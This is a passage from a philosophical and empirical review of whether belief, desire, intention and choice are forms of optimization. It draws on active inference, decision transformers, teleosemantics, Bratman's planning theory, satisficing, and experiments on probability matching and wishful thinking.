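The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, natural selection and experience have led people to expect to be fed and hydrated, so most people would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it surprising. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead in *Curious Inferences* that an agent must explore to reduce its errors over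 the long term, and that exploring leads it out of the room.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark explain goals as predictions with high precision, meaning that the brain gives them a lot of weight relative to the evidence against them. Some of these predictions, such as those about the body's internal state, are innate. Others come from habit, or from parents and friends. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe this explanation as an appeal to optimism: people predict full stomachs, and act when the prediction fails.

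"Optimism" is an odd name for it, as even some defenders of the theory admit. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* calls the dark-room problem easy to dismiss, but points out that an agent that expected to sit in the dark would be just as "optimistic" if it sought out a dark room. So optimism can't explain why people leave dark rooms. What they expect has to explain it, and critics say such expectations are simply desires.

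*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues for separating beliefs from desires. Beliefs track what is probable, desires track what is valuable, and the two have opposite directions of fit. In the operator's case, an ordinary belief that the machine is sound should have almost disappeared after eight alarms, but the "expectation" of a sound machine that motivates the operator to repair it has to survive all of them. A prediction that evidence doesn't weaken, and that leads people to change the world instead, functions as a desire.

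*Active inference and speech motor control* describes a related difficulty. A prediction can work as a belief if the brain gives more weight to the senses than to the prediction, or as a goal if it does the reverse. It can't work as both at once, but someone reaching for a cup has to keep track of where their hand is while wanting it somewhere else.

Formal models can avoid this by using separate distributions for what the agent believes and what it prefers, as *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) does. The paper notes correctly that active inference doesn't require an explicit reward function, but one is easy to construct by taking the logarithm of each preferred probability. Apart from the bonus for learning, an operator who "expects" silence with a probability of 0.99 chooses like someone who values silence 4.6 units more than an alarm. *Bayesian inferences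 about the self (and others)* even says it will call prior beliefs about goals simply "goals".

Some researchers accept that the theory needs an account of desire and try to build one. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as a chain of inferences from the agent's emotional state to how much confidence to place in particular courses of action.

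The charge of renaming seems right about the mathematics, since some priors have to function as desires. It would still be an important discovery if the brain handled beliefs and desires with the same mechanism. Klein is sceptical that it does. In *What do predictive coders want?*, he argues that solutions to the dark-room problem that rely on prediction alone either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He thinks Friston's general principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealization that is literally false.

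### Goals as models of the world

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) borrows from these theories but proposes a different way to think about goals. A utility function scores every possible state of the world, so it usually depends on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. A goal-model describes one ideal in detail and may not rank anything else. For example, an architect can have a clear sense of how the parts of a great cathedral should fit together without knowing how to score flawed cathedrals or which gambles between them to accept.

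Ngo compares this to what Demski calls control. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course, and doesn't calculate how bad a miss in each direction would be. Control works best close to the goal. A student who wants to run a major company is too far away to steer toward it, and first has to select a plan that is likely to succeed. Ngo suggests that the standards for choosing plans come from people's efforts to preserve their self-image, which he also regards as control. When a commenter asked where these self-images come from, the reply was that they fit earlier ones, and ultimately go back to whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded.

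Goal-models may describe ambitions well, but they are little help with the operator's decision. "A sound machine, running all day" is a clear ideal, but it doesn't determine whether avoiding a 2/3 chance of a fault is worth a cost of 5. Deciding that requires a way to compare imperfect outcomes, which a utility function provides.

### Asking a predictor what a winner would do

A comment under *On Goal-Models* discusses the decision transformer, a working example of choosing actions by prediction. Engineers train a program to predict what happens in recordings of, say, people playing Atari games. They then give the program the premise that the player eventually wins, have it predict the player's next move, and make that move. The program has no utility function and doesn't learn as it plays, but the commenter says it does a decent job with few resources. The commenter also lists three defects,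 which we can illustrate with factory examples.

The program treats signs of success as causes of it. Suppose 40% of machines are faulty, and success means shipping the day's order. Running a sound machine always achieves this, running a faulty one never does, and stopping for repairs achieves it 70% of the time. Experienced operators can hear a fault, so they run the sound machines and stop the faulty ones. In their records, success follows running every time and stopping only 70% of the time. Given success, a program that can't detect faults will infer a 68% probability that the operator ran the machine. But this program would succeed only 60% of the time by running the machine, compared with 70% by stopping, so it should stop.

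The program also may not choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose one repair method works 90% of the time and another works 30% of the time, but operators used the better one only 5% of the time. Among successful repairs, 14% used the better method (0.045 out of 0.33). The program learned to predict the operators, so it matches these proportions and uses the worse method 86% of the time.

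Finally, the program judges an action by what people usually did afterwards. Suppose an overhaul works only if the operator gets three later steps right, and the recorded operators got each one right half the time, so the overhaul succeeded one time in eight. If a quick patch succeeded 40% of the time and operators tried both equally often, the program starts an overhaul only 24% of the time. Yet if it did start one, it would suppose success again at each step and so take the right step every time, and the overhaul would always work.

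The commenter thinks people have similar faults, since they often ask what someone would normally do instead of what would work best. Correcting the third fault completely would require searching through the possible sequences of actions. That can take a lot of computation, and it would bring back the explicit search that Hubinger and colleagues use to define optimization. Prediction can therefore replace some of the work of choosing, but in these examples it does so reliably only if the people in the recordings already chose well.

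### Whether prediction and planning are different kinds of work

In his December 2025 essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that prediction and planning are the same. He describes getting out of bed by picturing himself getting up in a few seconds and letting that image turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He doesn't talk himself into believing that he will get up, which would break his rule of keeping factual questions separate from the benefits of believing something.

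Yudkowsky thinks proponents of active inference mistake an accident of biology for a deep law. The brain may reuse its prediction machinery to control movement, just as the body reuses a highly reactive waste product as a chemical signal, but other minds needn't work this way. He points to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which played well while keeping prediction and planning completely separate.

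A commenter agreed that the two are distinct for an agent with a few hypotheses and a few possible actions, but not for one with too many actions to consider one by one. Someone writing a blog post can't compare every possible post, so they decide about parts of it, such as which reader to write for and which ideas to include. To decide whether to write for Alice or Bob, the writer needs to predict whether the post will contain a particular idea. But the writer also decides whether to include that idea, and that decision depends partly on who the reader is. The commenter reported switching constantly between treating such questions as plans and as predictions, and suspected that other kinds of intelligence would have to do the same.

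For example, suppose the post is worth 10 if it is for Alice and includes the idea, 8 if it is for Bob and leaves the idea out, and nothing otherwise. A writer who thinks there is a 30% chance of including the idea values writing for Alice at 3 and writing for Bob at 5.6, so the writer chooses Bob and leaves the idea out. A writer who starts at 60% values Alice at 6 and Bob at 3.2, so that writer chooses Alice and includes the idea. In both cases the prediction helps bring about the outcome that the writer thought more likely, but the writer who starts at 30% ends up with a post worth 8 instead of 10.

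A writer who could compare all four combinations would pick the best one and wouldn't need the prediction. But twenty yes-or-no choices give over a million combinations, so the commenter seems right that agents with limited time will mix prediction and planning, and that this isn't only a quirk of human biology. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds for everything the writer doesn't control, such as whether Alice would enjoy the idea. Concluding that she would because the post depends on it is the same mistake as inferring from an imaginary success that the machine is sound.

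## Philosophical accounts of intentionality, intention and choice

When Yudkowsky distinguishes planning from predicting, he assumes that some states of mind are plans and others are predictions. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state one or the other, and some of their accounts make optimization central. These accounts are relevant to Dagon's claim that "intentionality is an optimization process", whether "intentionality" means acting on purpose or being about something. In the second sense, the claim is close to some theories of mind.

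### Aboutness and the intentional stance

The philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) held that mental states present objects to the mind, as a desire for chocolate presents chocolate. But the object needn't exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy can love Santa and hope to meet a unicorn. Water, by contrast, can run down a hill only if both the water and the hill exist. So a mental state's being about something doesn't look like an ordinary physical relation between two things.

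In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett asks how people work out what others believe, and contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal fact that observers can guess at. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation. Dennett takes something from both views. He describes a method of prediction, the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

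An observer applying the method to the operator first decides to treat the operator as rational. The observer then works out what the operator ought to believe, given their situation. Somebody who has just heard the alarm ought to think a fault fairly likely. Next, the observer works out what the operator ought to desire, such as keeping costs down. Finally, the observer predicts that the operator will do whatever best serves those desires given those beliefs, and so will stop the machine.

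Dennett's method assigns beliefs and desires together, assuming that the operator acts well given both, so neither comes first. This makes optimization part of what it is to have beliefs. But the method also needs a standard for which beliefs a person ought to have, and optimization doesn't supply it. In the earlier example, two operators made all the same choices, but one had a credence of 2/3 in a fault and the other had 1/3, with different utilities to compensate. If both had the same prior and heard the same alarm, the method favours 2/3 because the evidence supports it. Since the method uses a norm of belief to interpret choices, it can't also derive that norm from them.

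Machine learning researchers have formalized an idea related to the intentional stance. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its behavior well. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a score can't be objective, because it measures only how well a chosen model fits the system.

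Some of their cases seem less damaging than others. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so even random wandering is "optimal", but the definition reasonably gives all behaviour there a score of zero. It is harder to decide which goal to test for. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and in most mazes these goals predict the same path. Beliefs add to the uncertainty. If two mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell.

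### Content from selection and learning

Teleosemantics holds that a state's history, rather than an interpreter, determines what the state is about. It is partly a response to the problem of explaining how a thought can be mistaken. On a simple theory, a thought is about whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since paper can cause the thought "cat", the simple theory implies that the thought is about cats or paper, and so the person hasn't made a mistake.

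Teleosemantic theories explain mistakes as failures to perform a function. A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because earlier hearts were selected for doing so. Similarly, a mental state can have the function of corresponding to cats and still occur when there is no cat. Some versions hold that functions can come from learning by conditioning or the spread of ideas through a culture, as well as from natural selection.

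Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. One of his examples is a bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upward, where they die. Their internal magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe sediment is, but they were correct if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

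Ruth Millikan instead explains what a state represents by looking at the system that uses it. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and this behaviour spread because the things were often food. The system that catches prey did its job only when there was food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's visual state means that there is food. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar analysis of monkeys' alarm calls, in which the response of the monkeys that hear a call determines what the call is about.

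Papineau's own theory of belief starts with desire. Past selection favoured a desire because it produced a certain effect, and that effect is what the desire is for. A belief is true if the action it leads to would satisfy the desire. If somebody who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the action is that there is food in the fridge, because going there would get them food only if there were some in it. This reverses the order in which the operator's decision used belief and preference, since what a belief is about now depends on what a desire is for.

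These theories conflict in particular cases. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy seeing it. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But a kimu would walk happily into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, which suggests that it sees red and knows nothing about snorf. On Karen Neander's theory, the state is about red, because the kimu's visual system evolved to respond to red and never had any way of responding to snorf.

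If natural selection and learning are optimization, then on all these theories an optimization process comes before belief. But a belief with such a history may be no more of an optimizer than the bottle cap, so this doesn't quite make aboutness an optimization process. The process needn't have favoured accuracy. Millikan (1995) notes in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for every time it protects the eye. Similarly, if being caught by a fox is 100 times as bad for a rabbit as running from it, the rabbit does best to run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1%. Selection could then favour a danger signal that was wrong most of the time.

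### Swampman

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson described in 1987. By coincidence, a collision of particles produces an exact physical copy of Davidson, called Swampman. He would talk like Davidson. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics implies that his states have no functions and that he therefore has no beliefs.

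If Swampman has beliefs, believing doesn't require earlier optimization. He could hear the alarm, compute 0.36 ÷ 0.54 and stop the machine within a minute of coming into existence.

Defenders of teleosemantics have two main replies. One is that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is unreliable, because in the real world anything so intricately organized has come from some process of design. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. The gauge never acquired the function of measuring fuel, so it isn't broken, though we are inclined to say it is. The other reply is that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are, as chemistry is of what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition wouldn't be water, and Swampman's states might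 likewise fail to be beliefs.

The second reply is better, but it works only if the theory has enough other successes to override such a strong intuition. It is also hard to combine with the common view that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain. On that view, Swampman would have experiences of red, and it would seem to him that he was seeing something red. That seeming is already a state about something.

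In an exchange in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant would count thoughts as meaningful if they are well understood as "optimized for map-territory correspondence", much as the desire to win explains a grandmaster's moves. The other objects that nothing has optimized Swampman's thoughts, and that if describing them that way is merely useful, the theory has become Dennett's intentional stance rather than teleosemantics. The objection seems right, because "optimized" can describe either a history or a pattern that helps us predict behaviour, and Swampman has only the pattern.

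### States that describe and direct at once

Beliefs describe the world and desires direct action, but Millikan argues that simpler states do both. She names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call is descriptive because it works properly only if there is food, and directive because its function is to bring the chicks. The chicks probably respond directly, without first inferring what to do from a belief about where the food is and a desire to eat.

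Pure beliefs and pure desires require more than double-sided states do, because an animal must be able to combine them before either is useful. It can't make use of a record of where food is without a goal, or pursue a goal without information about how to reach it. Millikan expects that separate beliefs and desires evolved later than double-sided states.

If that is correct, neither belief nor choice came first in evolution, because both developed from something less specialized. But Millikan argues from what one would expect evolution to do, and she doesn't offer a record of it. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple states are double-sided, the core principles of teleosemantics imply that every representation is double-sided. In that case, the theory couldn't describe a change from double-sided states to pure beliefs.

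The rabbit's danger signal combines a 5% chance of a fox with how bad it would be to get caught, and the result is "run". An animal that kept the 5% as a separate estimate could use it again when it was starving and had less energy to spare for running.

Millikan thinks human intentions are probably double-sided too. Someone who intends to leave at six has a representation that will lead them to do so. They also need to know where they will be at six to plan dinner, and it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same information again as a prediction. This would help explain why Yudkowsky's image of getting out of bed feels like a prediction while working as a plan.

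### Intentions that settle a question

In the everyday sense, intentionality is about purposes and plans. Michael Bratman's (1987) planning theory treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which people form in advance and fill in as they go. He rejects the natural view that an intention is just the result of an optimization, a record of which option came out best given a person's beliefs and desires.

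Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, had already given reasons to think that intentions are a distinct state of mind. People sometimes choose one of several options that they find equally attractive. Their beliefs and desires don't favor any of the options, but once they decide, they intend one of them. Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. A person can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

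Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), uses the example of planning to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan doesn't specify how he will get to the airport, so he still has to decide that. He has arranged to meet an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost to choose between them. He optimizes only among the options his plans allow, so he never evaluates the limousine.

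Suppose that on Friday an airline offers to move a traveller's flight to Monday. All things considered, Monday would be better for him by $20. But to find that out, he would have to call his wife, the hotel and his office, which would take time worth $50 to him. If he reconsidered, he would rightly switch, but end up $30 worse off than if he had ignored the offer.

He can't usually work out in advance which offers are worth considering, because that would take much of the same effort. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits instead. Say that ten offers come along over the years, nine worth $20 and one worth $300, and that each costs $50 to consider. Considering them all would lose him $20, while a habit of considering only obviously large offers would gain him $250. Stable plans also help people coordinate, since others will make arrangements with someone who tends to stick to their plans,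 and an author is more willing to start a book if they expect to finish it.

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present information. That describes a credence fairly well. Under Bayes's rule, the operator's credence in a fault changes with every alarm and every silence, however slightly. An intention normally resists small changes, and it would be of little use if it didn't. So in this respect, intentional choice is further from continuous optimization than belief is from continuous updating.

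A person can also optimize without intending the result he achieves. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, with a reward for hitting either target. The machines are linked so that they shut down if he is about to hit both targets, which makes hitting both impossible. Suppose he has a 0.3 chance of hitting each target, independently of the other. Playing one game gives him a 0.3 chance of the reward, while playing both gives him 0.42, so he plays both. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he can't rationally have intended to hit it, because he was trying just as hard to hit the second and knew he couldn't hit both.

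This gives Dagon's claim some support. In Demski's terms, aiming at a target is optimization by control, and choosing between a cab and a bus is optimization by selection. But an intention also settles what to do, so the person stops comparing the options, and it is hard to see this settling as optimization.

### When sticking to a plan looks irrational

A habit of not reconsidering plans is hard to defend when breaking a plan would clearly be better. J. J. C. Smart had raised a similar objection to the view that people should follow whichever moral rules have the best consequences. He thought that if a rule is justified only by its consequences, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to follow it when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman responds by limiting what habits can justify. He thinks people should reconsider a plan when it is obvious to them that changing it is worth the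 trouble and they have no reason to distrust their judgment.

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle tests this limit. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill but not kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is difficult to see how you could form the intention.

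Edward McClennen argued that a person should be resolute, forming the intention and then drinking, because people with that policy get the money. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes a condition from David Gauthier that would support this, on which it is rational to keep a commitment, even when breaking it now looks better, if keeping it makes one's life go better than making no commitment at all would have. Drinking meets this condition, since a million dollars and an afternoon of illness are far better than neither. Bratman disagrees because, when the afternoon comes, drinking obviously achieves nothing.

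Both sides want people's lives to go well, so they disagree about whether to optimize the action or the policy. Bratman suggests that the answer may depend on who is choosing. Engineers who design a planning machine can give it whichever strategies work best in the long run, even if that means it will sometimes drink the toxin. But a person who reflects on both the strategy and the action has to find some way to ignore an overwhelming argument against drinking it.

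### Good enough choices and the cost of thinking

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. In one of his examples, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. The seller can lower the acceptable price if offers are poor and raise it if they are good.

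An obvious reply is that a person who counts the cost of searching is still optimizing. Suppose a factory is selling an old machine. Each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, it costs 2 to find another buyer, and a rejected buyer doesn't come back. The results depend on the lowest offer the seller will accept:

| Lowest acceptable offer | Average sale price | Average search cost | Average net result |
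|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 70 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 20 | 75 |

The best threshold is 80. A seller holding an offer of 80 has a 1 in 5 chance that the next one will be better, and if it is, it will be better by 10 on average. The expected gain from another search is therefore 2, which equals its cost. So "take the first offer of at least 80" is both satisficing and optimal. The same reply applies to Bratman's habits, which could be the best available policy for someone whose time is valuable.

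But to find the 80, the seller needed to know how offers vary and to do some algebra. Suppose this takes effort worth 3, and the seller would otherwise have guessed 70. The calculation improves the result by only 1.7, so it isn't worth doing. But the seller can't know that the gain is 1.7 without doing the calculation. They could roughly estimate whether calculating is likely to be worthwhile, but that takes effort too, and they could then ask whether the estimate was worth making. Bratman makes a similar point about plans. He says that people who regularly deliberated about whether to reconsider their plans would get "hopelessly tangled up".

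Because of the regress, a person can't have chosen every part of how they choose by optimizing, so at some point they must simply start. They may still choose well, since each further step may matter less than the one before, and a quick guess is often nearly as good as the best answer. Evolution, training or an engineer may have tuned the starting point, in which case the person's rule could be optimal even though the person didn't optimize it. Even then, the tuning may stop at good enough. Bratman requires only that the long-run effects of a person's habits exceed some threshold, and he expects designers to look for strategies close enough to optimal.

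It is also very easy to claim that a stopping rule is "really" optimal. If somebody accepts the first offer of 70 or more, an observer can say that each search must cost them 4.5, because 70 would then be the best threshold. The claim has content only if the observer can measure the cost separately.

### Believing on purpose

People don't seem able to choose their beliefs the way they choose between a cab and a bus. If they could, forming a belief would be one more kind of intentional choice. Suppose a machine's alarm has just gone off and someone offers the operator $1,000 to believe that the machine is sound. The operator can say that it is sound and run it as if it were, but it seems impossible to believe it just for the money.

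Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that our inability to believe at will isn't just a limitation of human psychology, because to believe something is to take it to be true. If someone could acquire a belief at will, they could acquire it whether or not it was true, and would know this. They couldn't then regard the resulting state as a belief, because they would know they had acquired it regardless of the facts.

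Jonathan Bennett replied to Williams in 1990 by imagining a community whose members can acquire beliefs at will and always forget that they did so. They could apparently still regard these states as beliefs afterwards. So Williams's argument probably shows only that people can't believe at will while fully aware of what they are doing.

Pamela Hieronymi's *Controlling Attitudes* (2006) traces the difficulty to what a belief is, rather than to what people remember. Someone who believes that the machine is faulty has settled the question of whether it is. The $1,000 is a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the machine is faulty. People can still control their beliefs by thinking again about what is true. They can also manage their beliefs from outside, as they might manage anything else. For example, the operator could visit a hypnotist, or could earn the $1,000 by repairing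 the machine and then believing, correctly, that it is sound.

Hieronymi argues that intentions work the same way as beliefs, and the toxin puzzle illustrates this. To intend to drink the toxin is to have settled the question of whether to drink it. The million dollars offered for intending to drink is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink, so a person cannot intend at will, just as they cannot believe at will.

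This counts against treating the inability to believe at will as proof that belief isn't optimization, since people can't intend at will either, yet they clearly optimize when they decide what to intend. The important difference is that the effects of drinking bear on whether to drink, whereas the effects of believing there is a fault don't bear on whether there is one. People can therefore compare options by their results when deciding what to do, but not when deciding what is true.

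### Choosing an inquiry and accepting its result

Investigating something is an action, and people can choose what to investigate, how, and for how long, partly by the value of the information they are likely to get. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), where "zetetic" means to do with inquiry, Jane Friedman argues that the norms for such choices can conflict with familiar norms of belief. In her example, someone stands in the street in Manhattan to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. They are surrounded by good evidence about other things, such as what the passers-by are wearing. Ordinary norms of belief permit them to draw conclusions from that evidence, but if they do, they will lose count.

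One way to reduce the conflict is to judge inquiries and beliefs separately. David Thorstad's *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024) defends a consequentialist account of inquiry for agents with limited abilities, on which how good an inquiry is depends on its results, including the time and effort it takes. If such an account covers only inquiry, it can imply that somebody should keep counting without implying that the evidence about the passers-by supports nothing. It also avoids the problem of Emily in the garden, because good consequences then justify only what a person does to find something out, not what they conclude.

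The distinction holds even when a person inquires for a bad reason. Suppose the operator wants to believe that the machine is sound, and decides to keep testing until their credence in this rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The operator should give this plan at most a two-thirds chance of success, because a Bayesian's possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one, and a two-thirds chance of reaching 0.9 already contributes 0.6 to that average. When the plan does succeed, the operator should expect the machine to be sound at least nine times in ten. The wish determines when the testing stops, but it doesn't make the final credence any less reasonable. An operator who ignored some of the alarms could reach 0.9 more often, but would no longer be accepting the results of the tests.

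## Measurements of how people and trained models form beliefs

People could depart from Bayes's rule in two ways. Their beliefs might not shift in proportion to the evidence, or their goals might distort what they believe. One can happen without the other. Suppose factory records support a credence of 0.4 in a fault, but an operator who dreads faults starts at 0.3. An alarm that should triple the odds of a fault then raises the operator's credence to 0.56 instead of 0.67. The operator's odds have tripled, from 3:7 to 9:7, so the response to the alarm is exactly proportional even though fear has lowered the final credence.

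### Bayesian averages and individual guesses

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Across seven kinds of quantity, including the lengths of films and pharaohs' reigns, the median answer was close to that of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distribution. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that these results are averages over many individuals. In their simpler model, each person knows only a small sample of cases, and two cases per person were enough to account for the data.

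Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, accept that individuals don't answer like the ideal Bayesian, but point out that the spread of answers in the cake study roughly matches the spread of the Bayesian's uncertainty. If 30% of such cakes bake for more than an hour, about 30% of people guess more than an hour. An ideal Bayesian trying to give the best single answer would give the same one every time.

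The same thing happens when people learn categories. Goodman and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the answers of more than 100 people who had studied examples from two categories and then classified seven test items. For each item, the share of people who chose a category closely matched the probability from a Bayesian model that averages over every possible rule. But the model poorly predicted individual people's sets of seven answers. Each person seemed to have adopted one or a few rules and applied them to all the items.

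Suppose 90 operators hear the alarm, and 60 become certain that the machine is faulty while 30 become certain that it is sound. Their average credence that it is faulty is 2/3, but none of them has that credence. Averages therefore can't show whether any individual's beliefs shift in proportion to the evidence.

Psychologists have studied similar behaviour, called probability matching, since at least the 1960s. If one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, people often pull the first lever about 70% of the time. This is right in 58% of trials (0.7² + 0.3²), while always pulling the first lever would be right in 70%. People should have 70% credence that the first lever will pay out, but they should pull it every time.

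### Why one sample might be enough

Vul and colleagues explain both findings by supposing that people decide by sampling. A sample is an imagined state of the world, and each state comes to mind in proportion to its probability. After an alarm, an operator who takes one sample imagines a faulty machine two times out of three and acts on whatever they imagined. An operator who takes many samples and goes with the majority will nearly always treat the machine as faulty.

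A few samples give a poor estimate of a probability but a fairly good choice between two options. Suppose the probability that the first option is right could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A random guess is right 50% of the time, one sample gives 67%, three give 70%, and unlimited sampling gives only 75%. If acting takes five seconds and each sample takes one more, an hour's work gives these results:

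| Samples per decision | Decisions in an hour | Share correct | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 50% | 360 |
| 1 | 600 | 67% | 400 |
| 3 | 450 | 70% | 315 |
| 5 | 360 | 71% | 257 |

Vul and colleagues find that when an error loses as much as a correct answer gains, one sample is best unless acting takes about ten times as long as sampling. Below that ratio, the time spent on more samples would prevent more decisions than it would improve. They think ratios near ten are reasonable for most laboratory tasks, but call this speculation.

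If people adjust how much they think, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier studies of probability matching. For each study, they calculated how much a participant could gain by always choosing the better option. They then estimated the number of samples participants took from how often they chose that option. The potential gain and the estimated number of samples had a correlation of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81.

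That evidence is encouraging but indirect. The studies differed in many other ways, and nobody observed the samples. People might also choose the better option more often simply because larger rewards make them more careful. The formulas for both quantities include the probability that the better option pays, so this shared term could produce part of the correlation.

If the explanation is right, people may optimize how long they think, since thinking longer is an action with benefits and drawbacks, but a sample isn't the result of maximizing anything. The analysis assumes that people can draw samples from the correct Bayesian distribution, and works out how much they should use this capacity for roughly accurate belief. It doesn't explain how they come to have the capacity, so it doesn't derive good beliefs from good choices.

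### Wishful thinking about shocks and losses

In the sampling studies, participants had little reason to want one answer to be true. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,714 participants, that gave people such a reason. In the first, a striped patch tilted to the left or right appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and the participant had to identify the tilt. If the patch tilted in the direction linked to a threat, the participant had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, and participants earned more for accuracy, so the best strategy was to report what they saw.

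Engelmann and colleagues regularly switched which direction was dangerous, so a general tendency to answer "left" couldn't affect the results. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. Later experiments were online and replaced the shocks with losses from money that participants had received at the start.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat or reward | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
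|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Gaining £0.50 | About −5 |

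The gap varied a lot but appeared in every experiment with a threat. Some people were also consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others. In experiments 2 to 4, a person's wishful thinking in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half.

The first experiment gives evidence that participants who reported the safe pattern believed it. Participants also stated how confident they were, and their pay rewarded honest answers. The effect on these stated beliefs was about the same size as the effect on their reports. On average, they put the probability that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%.

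The bias was larger when the evidence was weaker. In the first experiment it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest ones. Bayesian updating from a wishful starting point would produce a similar result, so this doesn't show that people distort weak evidence more. Suppose someone begins with a credence of 0.4 in the dangerous pattern instead of 0.5. Evidence that favours danger by 9 to 1 then takes them to 0.86 instead of 0.9, while evidence that favours it by only 3 to 2 takes them to 0.5 instead of 0.6. Engelmann and colleagues didn't ask for beliefs before each pattern appeared, so their data can't separate a wishful starting point from a wishful reading of the evidence.

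In the fifth experiment, participants in both groups could expect to end with £8. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 for each bad pattern, while the other started with nothing and gained £0.50 for each good one. Only the first group showed wishful thinking. The second group leaned slightly toward pessimism, perhaps as insurance, since reporting "no gain" earns the accuracy bonus if there is no gain. People who described themselves as risk-loving showed much less of this pessimism, which fits that explanation. Insurance would make people in the first group report "loss" more often, so it can't explain their wishful thinking.

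These results partly support the hypothesis that preferences leak into predictions, which comes from the March 2026 forum post described in the first section. The experiments confirm that threats can have this effect, and wishful thinking was weakly correlated with reported anxiety. But the chance of a gain produced no optimism, so wanting something was not enough. The results also support the post's claim that the distortion harms people's own goals. In the second experiment, accuracy on dangerous patterns with an £8 bonus was 60.3%, compared with 71.2% when no losses were possible. That difference cost participants £0.87 on average, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where Engelmann and colleagues recruited them.

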